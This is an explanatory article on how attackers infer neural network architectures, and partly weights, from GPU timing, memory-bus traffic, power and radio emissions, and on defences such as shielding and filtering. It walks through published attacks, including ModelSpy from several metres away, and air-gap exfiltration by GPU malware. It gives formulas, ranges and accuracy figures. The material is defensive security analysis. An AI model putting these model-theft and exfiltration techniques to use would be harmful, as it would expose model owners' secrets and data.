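# Defending neural network architectures against side-channel theft from deployed hardware

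## What a running neural network leaks about its structure

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Owners often keep the design of those layers secret, even when they sell access to the network or ship it inside a product. But the chip that runs the network leaks part of the design, because its run time, power draw, electromagnetic emissions and memory traffic change with the layer it is computing. An outsider who records one of these signals can use it to infer the layers. Engineers call each of these signals a side channel, and a recording of it over time a trace.

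Researchers first exploited side channels in the 1990s, to recover secret keys from smart cards and other cryptographic devices, and applied the same techniques to neural networks about two decades later. Defenders have since tried four approaches: keeping the signal inside the device, adding noise to it, changing the execution so that the trace suggests a different network, and making all networks produce nearly the same trace. How well each works depends on what leaks and where the attacker can observe it.

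### Architecture and weights

A small network that sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten kinds might have four layers: a convolution, a pooling layer, a second convolution and a linear layer. A convolution slides small filters over the image and produces one filtered copy, or channel, for each filter. The pooling layer shrinks every channel by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The linear layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of other numbers and adds up the products to give ten scores, one per kind of image.

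The architecture of this network is the number of its layers, their types, order, connections and sizes. In this example, the first convolution has 64 filters and the second has 128, and each filter is three pixels square. The weights are the numbers inside the filters and the grid, which the network learns in training. Even this small network has 403,136 weights, not counting the added constants called biases. Two companies could train the same architecture on different photographs and end up with different weights.

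Attackers usually need to know a network's architecture before they can extract its weights. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) reviewed physical side-channel attacks in *SoK* and found that every published method for extracting weights either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already knows it.

Weights are also much harder to steal. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker with a noise-free view of the leak. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key of the AES cipher, but 5,000 to build a working copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. For the deeper ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Part of the difficulty is that computers round when they add fractions,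 so different guesses at a weight can produce exactly the same sum. Data also vary less in the deeper layers, which leaves the attacker less to correlate. Several groups have extracted architectures from working GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large networks), but recovering all of a network's exact weights in realistic conditions remains an open problem.

### Why each layer has its own signature

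A running network leaks its architecture through its workload. The table shows how much work the example network does to process one image, assuming that each layer reads its input and weights once and that the convolutions keep the image's width and height.

| Layer | Multiplications | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 1,769,472 | 4,800 | 65,536 |
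| Pooling, 2 by 2 | 0 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Convolution, 64 to 128 channels | 18,874,368 | 90,112 | 32,768 |
| Linear, 32,768 inputs to 10 outputs | 327,680 | 360,448 | 10 |

The amount of data a layer reads and writes, and the number of multiplications it does, reveal both its type and its size. Pooling does no multiplication, while the linear layer reads more data than any other layer and writes almost none. The second convolution does over ten times the arithmetic of the first, and doubling its number of filters would double both its multiplications and its output.

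NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives a simple rule for turning such counts into run time. A GPU can fetch data and calculate at once, so an operation takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

time ≈ max(bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic rate)

On the company's V100 chip, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 139 operations per byte fetched from off-chip memory. A linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte at a batch size of 512, so arithmetic limits its speed. At a batch size of one, the same layer performs one operation per byte, and memory limits its speed. Memory also limits max pooling, which performs 2.25 operations per byte, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and performs 0.25. The rule is a first approximation, and it fails for work too small to fill the chip, such as the toy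 network above, which would leave a V100 mostly idle. But it explains why layers differ in duration and in the balance of arithmetic and memory traffic, and why one layer can leave different traces at different batch sizes.

These patterns are more useful to an attacker because they mostly stay the same from run to run. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, attribute architecture theft to the fact that networks execute deterministically. They ran a compiler's automatic tuner on one convolution with three different search budgets, and it chose the same schedule each time. An attacker can therefore record and compare many inferences (runs of the trained network on an input), or study an identical chip and expect the victim's to behave the same way.

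On a GPU, though, layers and signatures don't correspond one to one. The chip runs a network as a long sequence of small programs called kernels. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports 65 to 1,500 of them in a typical network. NVIDIA's software library had seven ways to compute a convolution and chose among them at run time. When Hu and colleagues tried to identify each kernel's layer from its duration and memory traffic alone, they got about 30 per cent wrong. The attack they developed to address this problem, now known as DeepSniffer, became a model for later work.

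### Where the attacker stands

An attacker may not need physical access to the machine. Cloud providers let many customers share a processor, and one customer's program can observe how another's affects the shared hardware. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks of this kind. In Cache Telepathy, the attacker monitored a CPU's cache, the small fast memory next to the processor, to see which parts of a shared mathematics library the victim was using, and reconstructed convolutional networks from the pattern. In Leaky DNN, a similar attack on shared GPUs, the attacker measured delays when the chip switched between programs. Some attackers on a shared GPU can also read its performance counters, which track cache and memory activity.

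An attacker with physical access to a device, such as a car's computer or a smart camera, can tap the wires between its chips. The memory bus reveals the address and time of each access and whether it is a read or a write. On a machine with a separate GPU, the link from the main processor (PCIe) also reveals when each kernel starts and ends and how much data goes in and out. DeepSniffer infers the architecture from these signals alone. It ignores the contents of memory, so encrypting the data does not stop it. An attacker who opens one device also learns the architecture in every other device that runs the same network.

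A probe on or near the chip can measure its power consumption or its near field, the region close to a source where electromagnetic fields fade quickly with distance. In an early demonstration, *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) measured two microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM, as they ran small networks of fully connected layers. These chips run operations one after another, so the number of layers and the number of neurons in each could be read directly from the trace. The duration of each activation function (the non-linear step after a layer, such as ReLU) identified which function it was. The weights had to be recovered statistically, by guessing a value, predicting the power it would draw, and checking the prediction against many measurements with known inputs. Working layer by layer, the attack estimated weights to within about 0.01. A GPU performs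 thousands of operations at once, which blurs this detail, and recovering weights from microcontrollers is little evidence that the same can be done for large networks on large chips. Recovering the architecture carries over better, and *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, by Maia, Xiao and colleagues, targeted it through the magnetic field of a GPU.

In the far field, farther from the device, the signal travels as radio waves. It is weaker and noisier there, but the attacker does not have to open or even approach the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used far-field signals to read the architectures of neural networks running on GPUs from up to six metres away, in an attack they named ModelSpy.

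A defence has to match the attacker's position. A shielded case does not stop a program on the same chip from observing the cache, and locking the performance counters does not stop an attacker from measuring electromagnetic emissions with an antenna. Oblivious RAM, which conceals the memory addresses a processor is using, would hide the best evidence from an attacker tapping the bus, but an attacker could still measure the chip's power use and timing. Batina and colleagues note that earlier work on machine-learning algorithms that hide their memory, disk and network accesses left power and timing attacks out of scope.

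### From a trace to a stand-in network

Attacks that recover unfamiliar network architectures from GPUs mostly follow one procedure. The attacker first runs many randomly generated networks on hardware similar to the victim's and records the traces. Having built these networks, the attacker can label each part of every trace with the correct layer. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 networks with random sizes and branches. Li and colleagues, who rebuilt the attack to test a defence, generated 6,000 for each of two image sizes. The designs are random because a system trained only on well-known networks can only pick the nearest well-known network. The attacker has to complete this stage once per type of device. Horváth and colleagues list access to an identical device among the field's general assumptions, so a defender who can prevent that access gains some protection.

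The attacker next divides the victim's trace into layers and identifies the type of each, a step called layer segmentation. DeepSniffer adapts its method from speech recognition. Just as a listener can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, an attacker can use design conventions to help identify a layer. Normalisation tends to follow a convolution, for example, and a linear layer seldom comes directly after one. DeepSniffer describes each kernel by six features, including its duration and the volume of data it reads and writes, and a trained model picks the most probable sequence of layers as a whole. With a bus tap, the attacker can also recover the connections between layers. If one layer writes to an address and a later layer reads from it, data flowed between them. Inference never writes to the weights, so reading them is not mistaken for a connection between layers.

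Sizes follow from data volumes and a little algebra. For a convolution with filters K pixels wide, a border of P added pixels and a step of S pixels between filter positions, the output height is

H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − K) ÷ S⌋ + 1

and the width works in the same way. Suppose an attacker sees the second convolution of the example network write 32,768 numbers, and knows that its input was 16 by 16. With K = 3, P = 1 and S = 1 the output is also 16 by 16, so there must be 128 channels. But a step of two pixels would give an output of 8 by 8 and 512 channels, which also makes 32,768. The volume of weights that the layer reads would settle the matter, 73,728 against 294,912. Real extractions face many such ambiguities, and Hu and colleagues search the space of sizes that fit the constraints. Li and colleagues instead trained a statistical model on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions. (Many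 papers call these sizes hyperparameters, a word that Hu and colleagues keep for training settings such as the learning rate.)

At this point the attacker has the architecture but not the weights. They can train it, for example on the victim network's outputs for their queries, to get a surrogate model that stands in for the original. They can then use the surrogate to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, and try them on the victim network.

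For DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues used nvprof, NVIDIA's own profiling software, on a K40 GPU to produce the information that a physical bus tap would supply. They did not tap a bus, so their experiment establishes how much bus traffic reveals when someone collects it cleanly, but gives defenders much less evidence about how hard it is to collect.

### Scoring an extraction

To compare attacks and defences, researchers need to say how wrong an extracted architecture is. For the layer sequence, the usual measure is the layer error rate (LER). It counts the fewest edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions of one layer) that turn the extracted sequence into the true one, and divides by the true number of layers:

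LER = edits ÷ true number of layers

The example network is conv-pool-conv-linear. If an attacker extracts conv-conv-pool-conv-linear-linear, deleting one convolution and one linear layer recovers the original. Those two edits, divided by the original's four layers, give an LER of 0.5. Xiao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised Levenshtein distance.

LER can exceed 1 because the extracted sequence can be any length, while the divisor is fixed. If an attacker extracts ten layers from the four-layer network, correcting the sequence takes at least six deletions, so the LER is at least 1.5. An empty guess has an LER of exactly 1, because every true layer must be inserted. Li and colleagues disguised a ResNet-18 so that the extracted sequence needed 44 edits to correct, an LER of 2.44.

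LER weights all layers equally. DeepSniffer's prediction for ResNet-34 had an LER of 0.040 because it missed or invented a few normalisation and ReLU steps, but every convolution was in place. A far more serious mistake could produce the same score. Li and colleagues do not label normalisation and ReLU at all, because compilers usually merge them into the neighbouring layer, so their figures are not strictly comparable with DeepSniffer's. DeepSniffer's LER ranged from 0.017 on VGG-19 to 0.132 on NASNet, a large and intricate network. Much of this accuracy comes from considering each kernel in the context of the whole sequence. On networks with branches, a classifier that did so had an LER of 0.104, against 0.5 for one that judged each kernel alone.

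For sizes there is the dimension error rate (DER), which Li and colleagues define for a single convolution. It adds the relative error in the number of input channels to the relative error in the number of output channels:

DER = |c − c\*| ÷ c\* + |j − j\*| ÷ j\*

Here c and j are the extracted numbers of input and output channels, and the asterisk marks the true ones. In one of their tests, an attacker read a disguised layer with 64 input and 128 output channels as having 207 and 93. The DER is 143/64 + 35/128, or about 2.5, nearly all of it from the input channels. Underestimating a channel count adds at most 1, while overestimating it can add any amount, so a large DER usually means that the attacker overestimated.

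The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures the quality of the recording. It is the power of the useful signal divided by the power of the noise, often given in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

These measures give a rough estimate of how much each signal reveals about a network's structure. Li and colleagues trained extractors on three sets of information about undisguised networks. They took all of it from a profiler, so the traces were free of noise, and used one GPU for small images and a newer one for large images. The LER ranges cover five versions of the extractor.

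| What the attacker sees | LER, small images | LER, large images | DER, small / large images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time of each operation | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | 0.46 / 0.16 |
| Run time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Run time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

An attacker who can observe run time, cache counters and memory traffic makes almost no mistakes. Without the cache counters and memory traffic, the attacker makes more mistakes, especially about sizes, but run time alone still yields a layer sequence that is at least two-thirds correct. Closing only the memory channel therefore makes the theft less exact but does not prevent it. Li and colleagues group electromagnetic attackers with those who observe only run time, because emissions reveal how long each operation lasts. This probably underestimates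 electromagnetic attackers, since the far-field signal that Xiao and colleagues recorded also rises and falls with memory traffic.

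## The ModelSpy attack: reading a GPU's network from several metres away

Xiao and colleagues presented ModelSpy in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The attacker uses an antenna and a small software-controlled radio, which together fit in a backpack. The attacker does not need to run a program on the victim's machine, attach a sensor to it, send the network any inputs, or know the size of the inputs the network is processing. The attack therefore undermines any defence that relies on keeping attackers out of the room.

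### How the layers get onto a radio signal

Several parts of a GPU repeat the same electrical action at a steady rate. Voltage regulators switch on and off, the memory clock ticks, and refresh circuits top up the charge in the memory cells. Each of these parts acts as a weak radio transmitter and emits a steady signal called a carrier. When a network runs, the GPU moves data in and out of its main memory (DRAM), and this activity changes the carrier's strength. AM radio works in the same way: the station transmits at a fixed frequency and varies the strength of the transmission to follow the sound. In simplified form, the signal that reaches the antenna is a product:

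received signal(t) = carrier(t) × memory activity(t)

Layers differ in how much data they move, so the received signal steps up and down as the network passes from one layer to the next. Xiao and colleagues checked this by recording a GPU's memory activity with profiling software and comparing it with the radio signal. The two rose and fell together over the whole run but differed in detail, because the GPU's calculations also affect its emissions.

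To meet interference rules, manufacturers already limit these emissions with spread-spectrum clocking, which varies the clock's frequency slightly. This spreads the energy over a band of frequencies and lowers the peak. But the layer pattern is in the signal's strength, and the clocking changes only its frequency, so a receiver that covers the whole band still picks up the pattern. An attacker can also reverse the spreading, because the frequency varies in a regular cycle. Liang, Zhan and colleagues did this for an RTX 2080 in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, a far-field attack from 2022, and concentrated the energy back into a band about 0.4 MHz wide.

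The signal also covers far more of the spectrum than the clock's wandering frequency would explain. The memory clocks of the five GPUs in the ModelSpy experiments all run above 6 GHz, beyond the radio's range, yet the same inference was detectable from 5 to 6 GHz, so blocking a single frequency would clearly not be enough. Xiao and colleagues attribute this spread partly to abrupt changes in memory activity, since a sudden step in a signal spreads its energy across many frequencies. Their mathematical model uses the memory clock to represent all the sources, so a defender cannot use it to tell which component radiates most.

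### From a noisy recording to a list of layers

ModelSpy first cleans the recording by removing brief spikes caused by other electronics, rescaling the signal to reduce the effect of distance, and smoothing it down to 10,000 readings a second. A neural network then examines the whole recording at once and assigns a layer type to every reading. Like DeepSniffer, it uses the surrounding sequence to resolve doubtful cases, which matters more here because the signal is much worse. A set of smaller networks estimates each layer's sizes, such as the width of a convolution's filters. If the estimates for a size differ between readings within one layer, ModelSpy uses the most common one.

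The hard part is getting enough labelled examples to train this system. A radio recording does not show where one layer ends and the next begins, so the attacker has to line it up with a log from the GPU. Profiling software records memory activity and layer labels together automatically. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the system on memory traces from 2,300 architectures, then adjusted it with radio recordings from only 260. Without the memory traces, segmentation accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent, and accuracy on sizes from about 94 to 86 per cent.

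Pre-training lets an attacker prepare for new hardware or software with little effort, since most of the work is automatic. It also requires no access to the victim, because the attacker runs the profiler only on their own machine.

### How accurate the extraction is

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on five NVIDIA consumer cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. They generated 2,820 architectures with between 2 and 152 layers, some random and others variants of well-known networks. Of the 141,000 inference trials in their dataset, 115,000 are memory traces for pre-training and 26,000 are radio recordings, split evenly between training and testing. The 260 test architectures were all new to the system.

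With the antenna one metre from the computer, ModelSpy labelled 97.6 per cent of readings with the correct layer type and got 94.0 per cent of the layer sizes right. AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, gives the 97.6 per cent figure directly after the six-metre range, so readers could easily mistake it for the accuracy at six metres.

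The segmentation figure also makes the attack look more successful than it is, because long layers fill more of the recording than short ones. In the magnetic attack by Maia and colleagues, convolutions accounted for 75 per cent of the test readings on one GPU, so labelling every reading "convolution" would have been 75 per cent accurate. The equivalent figure for ModelSpy will differ, because its test set has a different mix of layers, including transformers. But a segmentation accuracy of 70 per cent may still mean the attacker has learned very little.

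The layer error rate is a stricter measure because a short layer counts as much as a long one. ModelSpy's average was 0.14, or roughly one correction for every seven layers. The rate was lowest for variants of AlexNet (0.046), VGG (0.079) and the language model BERT (0.093). ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which are deeper and have connections that skip layers, had rates of 0.15 and 0.20.

Operations that finish quickly cause most of the difficulty. At 10,000 readings a second, an inference lasting a tenth of a second produces only about 1,000 readings, and a deep network can have several hundred steps. Linear layers, normalisation, average pooling and additions had the lowest segmentation scores, partly because some of them were also rare in the training data. Sizes were hardest to recover for LSTM layers, which process a sequence step by step through many brief kernels. ModelSpy got 78.3 per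 cent of these right, compared with at least 89.6 per cent for convolutional and transformer layers. Despite these mistakes, surrogates built from the extracted architectures improved adversarial attacks on the victim.

### One inference is enough

ModelSpy appears to work from a single inference. The radio recordings last 0.12 seconds on average, and one run of ResNet-101 takes about 0.1 seconds on these GPUs. Xiao and colleagues do not describe combining several runs. Limiting the number of queries would therefore not stop the attack, and someone walking past the room could have enough time to collect a usable recording.

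It also means that an attacker could probably improve on the published range. Averaging *n* aligned recordings of the same computation reduces the power of random noise by a factor of *n*. A hundred recordings would in principle raise the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels, as much as moving from ten metres to one in open space, where a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance. The real improvement would be smaller, because weak recordings are hard to align and some interference is not random. A better antenna could also extend the range. In a preliminary experiment with a dish antenna, ModelSpy worked from more than ten metres. Defenders should not treat six metres as a safe distance, because it is the range of only one backpack-sized design.

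### What makes the attack weaker

Xiao and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time, mostly with the RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unfamiliar networks per test. The average in the last row covers all five cards.

| Condition | Readings labelled correctly | Sizes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
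| Trained on both, victim uses TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Trained on a different generation of GPU | 70.5% | 67.7% |

An attacker can still recover most of the network's structure at five metres, but segmentation accuracy falls to 42.3 per cent at seven metres. Wood, glass and concrete walls all made little difference, although the wall tests appear to have used the default distance of one metre. A wall might matter more at five metres, where the signal is already close to the limit.

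The attacker's knowledge of the victim's system matters as much as distance. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network libraries, implement the same layer differently, so an attack model trained on traces from one is less accurate on traces from the other. Training on both restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. Concealing which library a product uses is weak protection, because an attacker can train on all the likely ones.

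Accuracy also depends on which GPU model the attacker trained on. When the attacker trained on one card and attacked another of the same generation, segmentation accuracy averaged 91.6 per cent for the 30 series and 85.5 per cent for the 40 series. Across generations it dropped to 70.5 per cent, and the worst pairing scored 60.3 per cent. Keeping the hardware secret therefore gives a defender some protection, at least until the attacker buys more cards. Xiao and colleagues seem to have trained and tested on the same physical cards, so it is unclear whether a second copy of the same model would behave identically. The magnetic attack provides some evidence that attacks transfer between copies, because accuracy barely changed when Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080 and attacked another in a different computer.

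ModelSpy is also less accurate on layer types and sizes missing from its training data, such as convolutions with filters an even number of pixels wide. A company with unusual layers would be harder to attack, unless the attacker thought to include those layers in the training data. Merging operations, as many compilers do, gives less protection, because accuracy falls only slightly once the attacker adds merged layers such as "convolution plus ReLU" to the list of possible labels.

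The ModelSpy experiments also used batches of at least 64 images, which keep the GPU busy and the signal strong. A car or security camera may process one image at a time. Liang and colleagues found a usable signal from an RTX 2080 processing single images of 96 by 96 pixels, but could not distinguish the layers with batches of three images of 28 by 28 pixels. Products that run small networks on single images may therefore leak less than the GPUs in the ModelSpy experiments, though the attack's accuracy in that setting is unknown.

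### What earlier attacks could do

In 2022, Maia and colleagues published a magnetic attack that used a three-dollar sensor on the GPU's power cable. The current in the cable changes with the GPU's workload and produces a magnetic field. The field fades so quickly with distance that the sensor had to be within millimetres of the cable, where the signal is clean. From one query of known input size, the attack recovered the exact layer sequence for 40 of 64 test networks, with an average layer error rate of 0.118.

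That is slightly better than ModelSpy's result from a metre away, though the networks and GPUs were different. When Xiao and colleagues retrained the magnetic attack on their own far-field recordings, its layer error rate rose to 0.49. The leak is easy to read up close, and ModelSpy's contribution was to read it from far enough away that noise obscures most of the signal.

Liang and colleagues had shown in 2022 that some of the pattern is still detectable at a distance. They recorded an RTX 2080 running VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from two metres away, with and without a 16-centimetre-thick drywall partition in between. Inspecting the recordings by eye, they could recognise convolutions and linear layers by their shapes. ReLU and pooling steps were too short to tell apart, so an attacker would have to guess them from design conventions.

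Liang and colleagues inferred layer sizes from how long each layer ran. Doubling the number of filters in a convolution roughly doubled its time. For one input size, the convolution took about 14,200 samples of the recording with 32 filters, 27,500 with 64, and 52,800 with 128. However, some combinations of filter size, step and filter count took almost equally long, and an attacker would need several runs to separate them. Liang and colleagues called their results preliminary and gave no overall accuracy. Their experiment is good evidence that the leak exists on an older generation of GPU, but it provides little evidence of how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

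### Kraken and the weights

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Kraken* whether weights also leak over a distance. They first placed a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They used hundreds of thousands of traces and chose the network's inputs to isolate one weight at a time.

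They then tested an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. With an antenna one metre away, behind glass, they tried to recover one weight from each of three grids in the first layer. They assumed the attacker already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values. They recorded 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, or two million traces in all. After they averaged the traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the last.

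This shows that some information about weights reaches the far field, but not nearly enough to steal a model. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical, whereas ModelSpy extracts most of an architecture from one recording. This is probably partly because the two attacks use different emissions. The amount of memory traffic reveals the architecture, and Horvath and colleagues found much stronger emissions at the memory's frequency than at the core clock's. They still measured emissions at the core clock's frequency because the circuits that handle individual weights are closer to that clock.

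### Large language models and data centres

ModelSpy has extracted the architectures of BERT variants, which use the same kind of transformer layers as today's chatbots but are far smaller. For larger language models, Xiao and colleagues show only recordings, labelled ChatGPT and Llama, with a visible pattern, and do not report extracting either architecture. Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens (pieces of text) that Llama generated, because each token requires another pass through the network and each pass was visible in the trace. This count reveals the length of an answer but not the model's design.

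The largest models also run on many GPUs at once, which may each compute different layers or share a single layer. An antenna across the room would receive all their signals mixed together. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate them, but leave this to future work. In a data-centre rack, the attacker would also have to deal with metal enclosures and neighbouring machines running other people's networks.

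The hardware also differs. All three far-field experiments used consumer cards, whose memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. Many data-centre GPUs have their memory stacked inside the processor's package, and its emissions may be stronger or weaker at a distance. These differences make it doubtful that ModelSpy would transfer directly to a data centre, but no one has tested them as defences. They also don't protect against attackers inside the machine. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the Spy in the GPU-box attack, in which a program on one GPU gathered information about a model on another from cache contention.

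### Training as a target

All of these electromagnetic attacks record inference. Training also begins with a forward pass from the first layer to the last. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The computer then adjusts the weights and starts again with new data. For the four-layer network in the previous section, one training step would run convolution, pooling, convolution and linear, go back through the same layers in reverse order, and then update the weights. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because most layers have to calculate corrections for their inputs as well as their weights.

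An extractor trained only on inference would not recognise much of this, but an attacker could label training steps with the same profiling software and train a new extractor. Each step would give the attacker two passes through the architecture, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times, which provides many more recordings to average. However, companies usually train large networks on many GPUs in guarded buildings, while the finished network may run in a car or a shop where anyone can approach it. A small company that trains on a workstation in an ordinary office has much less physical protection.

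The best-known attack on training is Leaky DNN (2020), the shared-GPU attack mentioned earlier. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the switching delays it measured revealed even the dimensions of layers. A developer can avoid this attack by not sharing the GPU, but an unshared GPU still emits radio signals while it trains.

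## Keeping the signal in: shielding, filtering and distance

Containment weakens the signal that reaches an attacker's antenna, using a metal enclosure, filters on the cables, or more distance between the machine and the nearest outsider. It needs no change to the network and adds nothing to inference time. It also protects whatever network the chip is running or training, so a company can replace the model without changing the defence.

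Containment also holds up better than a disguise against an attacker who has studied it. An attacker may learn to see through a disguise by training on disguised traces, but training cannot recover information that never reached the antenna. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the limit:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives the most information a channel can carry (C, in bits per second) from the width of its frequency band (B, in hertz) and its signal-to-noise ratio (S/N). *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses this theorem to work out how much data hidden transmitters could smuggle out of a data centre. The same limit applies to unintentional leaks. ModelSpy's 10,000 readings a second can represent a band at most 5,000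 Hz wide. If shielding cut the signal-to-noise ratio of those readings to 0.01, they could carry at most 72 bits a second. A typical recording of 0.12 seconds would then hold about nine bits, fewer than the 13 or so needed to identify four layers that could each be one of ten types. The attacker could still gather more by recording many inferences, but would have to stay within range for longer.

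### Where an enclosure leaks

A radio wave that hits metal pushes the metal's free electrons back and forth. The moving electrons produce another wave, which reflects most of the incoming wave and cancels nearly all of the rest just below the surface. The skin depth is the distance over which the field inside the metal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength, a loss of roughly 9 decibels. MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres at 800 MHz, so a sheet one millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths. In theory, it would weaken the wave by more than 1,200 decibels.

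No real enclosure comes close to that. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification, achieved about 100 decibels of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. That range includes the band ModelSpy uses. An enclosure is weakest at its seams, vents and cables.

A gap in the wall interrupts the currents flowing through the metal, and the gap then radiates like an antenna. Its length matters much more than its width. For a single slot no longer than half a wavelength, engineers often use this estimate:

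shielding in decibels ≈ 20 × log₁₀(wavelength ÷ (2 × slot length))

At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm. An enclosure with a slot 3 cm long therefore provides no shielding, while one with a slot 3 mm long provides 20 decibels and one with a slot 0.3 mm long provides 40. A door that touches its frame only every 3 cm leaks badly, even if the gap is too thin to see. Manufacturers press conductive gaskets into the joints to close these gaps.

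Vents have to be open, but they can be shielded with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. Air passes through the tubes, while a radio wave fades quickly in a tube much narrower than half its wavelength. In theory, a tube 3 mm wide and 12 mm deep weakens a 5 GHz wave by more than 100 decibels. MIRI also suggests running air, water and cables through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The vents must still let enough air through to keep the GPU from overheating, which would slow inference.

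A copper cable can defeat an otherwise good enclosure by picking up the signal inside and radiating it outside, so a power cable needs a filter where it crosses the wall. Optical fibre can replace copper for data, because glass does not conduct.

### How shielding changes the attack's range

Shielding effectiveness compares the field at a given point with and without the enclosure:

S = 20 × log₁₀(field without the enclosure ÷ field with it)

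Every 20 decibels cuts the field's amplitude by a factor of ten and its power by a factor of 100. In the far field, amplitude is proportional to 1/distance, so an attacker who loses nine-tenths of the amplitude has to come ten times closer to get it back:

new range = old range × 10^(−S/20)

A higher-gain antenna extends the range by collecting more of the signal from the direction it points in. G decibels of extra gain multiply the range by 10^(G/20). The table applies both rules to ModelSpy's six-metre range.

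| Shielding | Range with the original antenna | Range with 10 dB more gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 m | 19 m |
| 20 dB | 60 cm | 1.9 m |
| 40 dB | 6 cm | 19 cm |
| 60 dB | 6 mm | 1.9 cm |

These figures are predictions. Xiao and colleagues did not test ModelSpy against a metal enclosure, and the walls they tested conduct electricity poorly. The calculation also ignores indoor reflections, and the 1/distance rule fails within a few centimetres of the source. The shortest ranges in the table mean that the attacker would have to touch the machine.

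Even weak shielding could hinder an attacker near the limit of their range. Moving from five metres to seven weakens the signal by only 3 decibels in open space, yet it halved ModelSpy's segmentation accuracy. The same loss would make little difference to an attacker one metre away.

An ordinary computer case provides some shielding. MIRI describes BitJabber, a program that transmits data by radio from a computer's memory, with a range of about 3 metres through a standard metal case and more than 8 metres through tempered glass. By the range formula, the metal case weakens the signal by at least 8.5 decibels more than the glass one. But BitJabber transmits below 1 GHz, and the slots in the same case would leak more at ModelSpy's higher frequencies.

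A defender has to allow for improvements to the attacker's equipment. ModelSpy reached over 10 metres with a dish antenna, which implies at least 4.4 decibels more gain than the six-metre design. Doubling a dish's diameter adds about 6 decibels and doubles the range, though a large dish is hard to hide in a corridor. Averaging 100 well-aligned recordings could add up to 20 decibels more. To keep an attacker with 10 decibels of extra gain and 100 recordings to within 60 cm, a defender would need 50 decibels of shielding instead of 20.

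### Why magnetic fields get through

Metal is much less effective against slow magnetic fields. A changing field drives currents in the metal that produce an opposing field, and these currents are weaker when the field changes more slowly. In copper, the skin depth is less than a thousandth of a millimetre at 5 GHz but about 2 mm at 1 kHz, so a foil that blocks radio waves can be almost transparent to a slow magnetic field. A steady field drives no currents. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and Elovici, 2018) gives the example of a compass, which still works inside a Faraday cage (a closed conducting enclosure). Thick steel or special nickel-iron alloys can divert slow fields, but they add weight and cost.

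GPUs produce strong fields of this kind. A consumer card that uses 100 to 450 watts at 12 volts draws roughly 8 to 38 amperes through its power cable, and the current changes with the workload. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes MagWhisper, a system that uses this field to get data out of a computer with no network connection. Malware on the computer makes the GPU alternate between arithmetic and memory reads, so that the magnetic field fluctuates at one of two frequencies, one for 0 and the other for 1. On most of the cards tested, these frequencies were around 1 kHz or below.

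Researchers put a computer in a Faraday cage and hid a three-dollar magnetic sensor in a nearby drawer. At 72 bits a second, the sensor misread 0.9 per cent of the bits, and a simple error-correcting code cut that to less than 0.1 per cent. They do not give the cage's shielding effectiveness, so the result does not show how a high-grade enclosure would perform. The range was also short, with 5.5 per cent of the bits wrong at 35 cm, the greatest distance in their magnetic tests.

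The same malware also changes the radio emissions of the GPU's memory. With a directional antenna tuned to 5.5 GHz, the group received data from 14 metres away with an error rate below 0.7 per cent. This version uses the same part of the spectrum as ModelSpy. Its drawback, according to Xiao and colleagues, is that shielding can block it.

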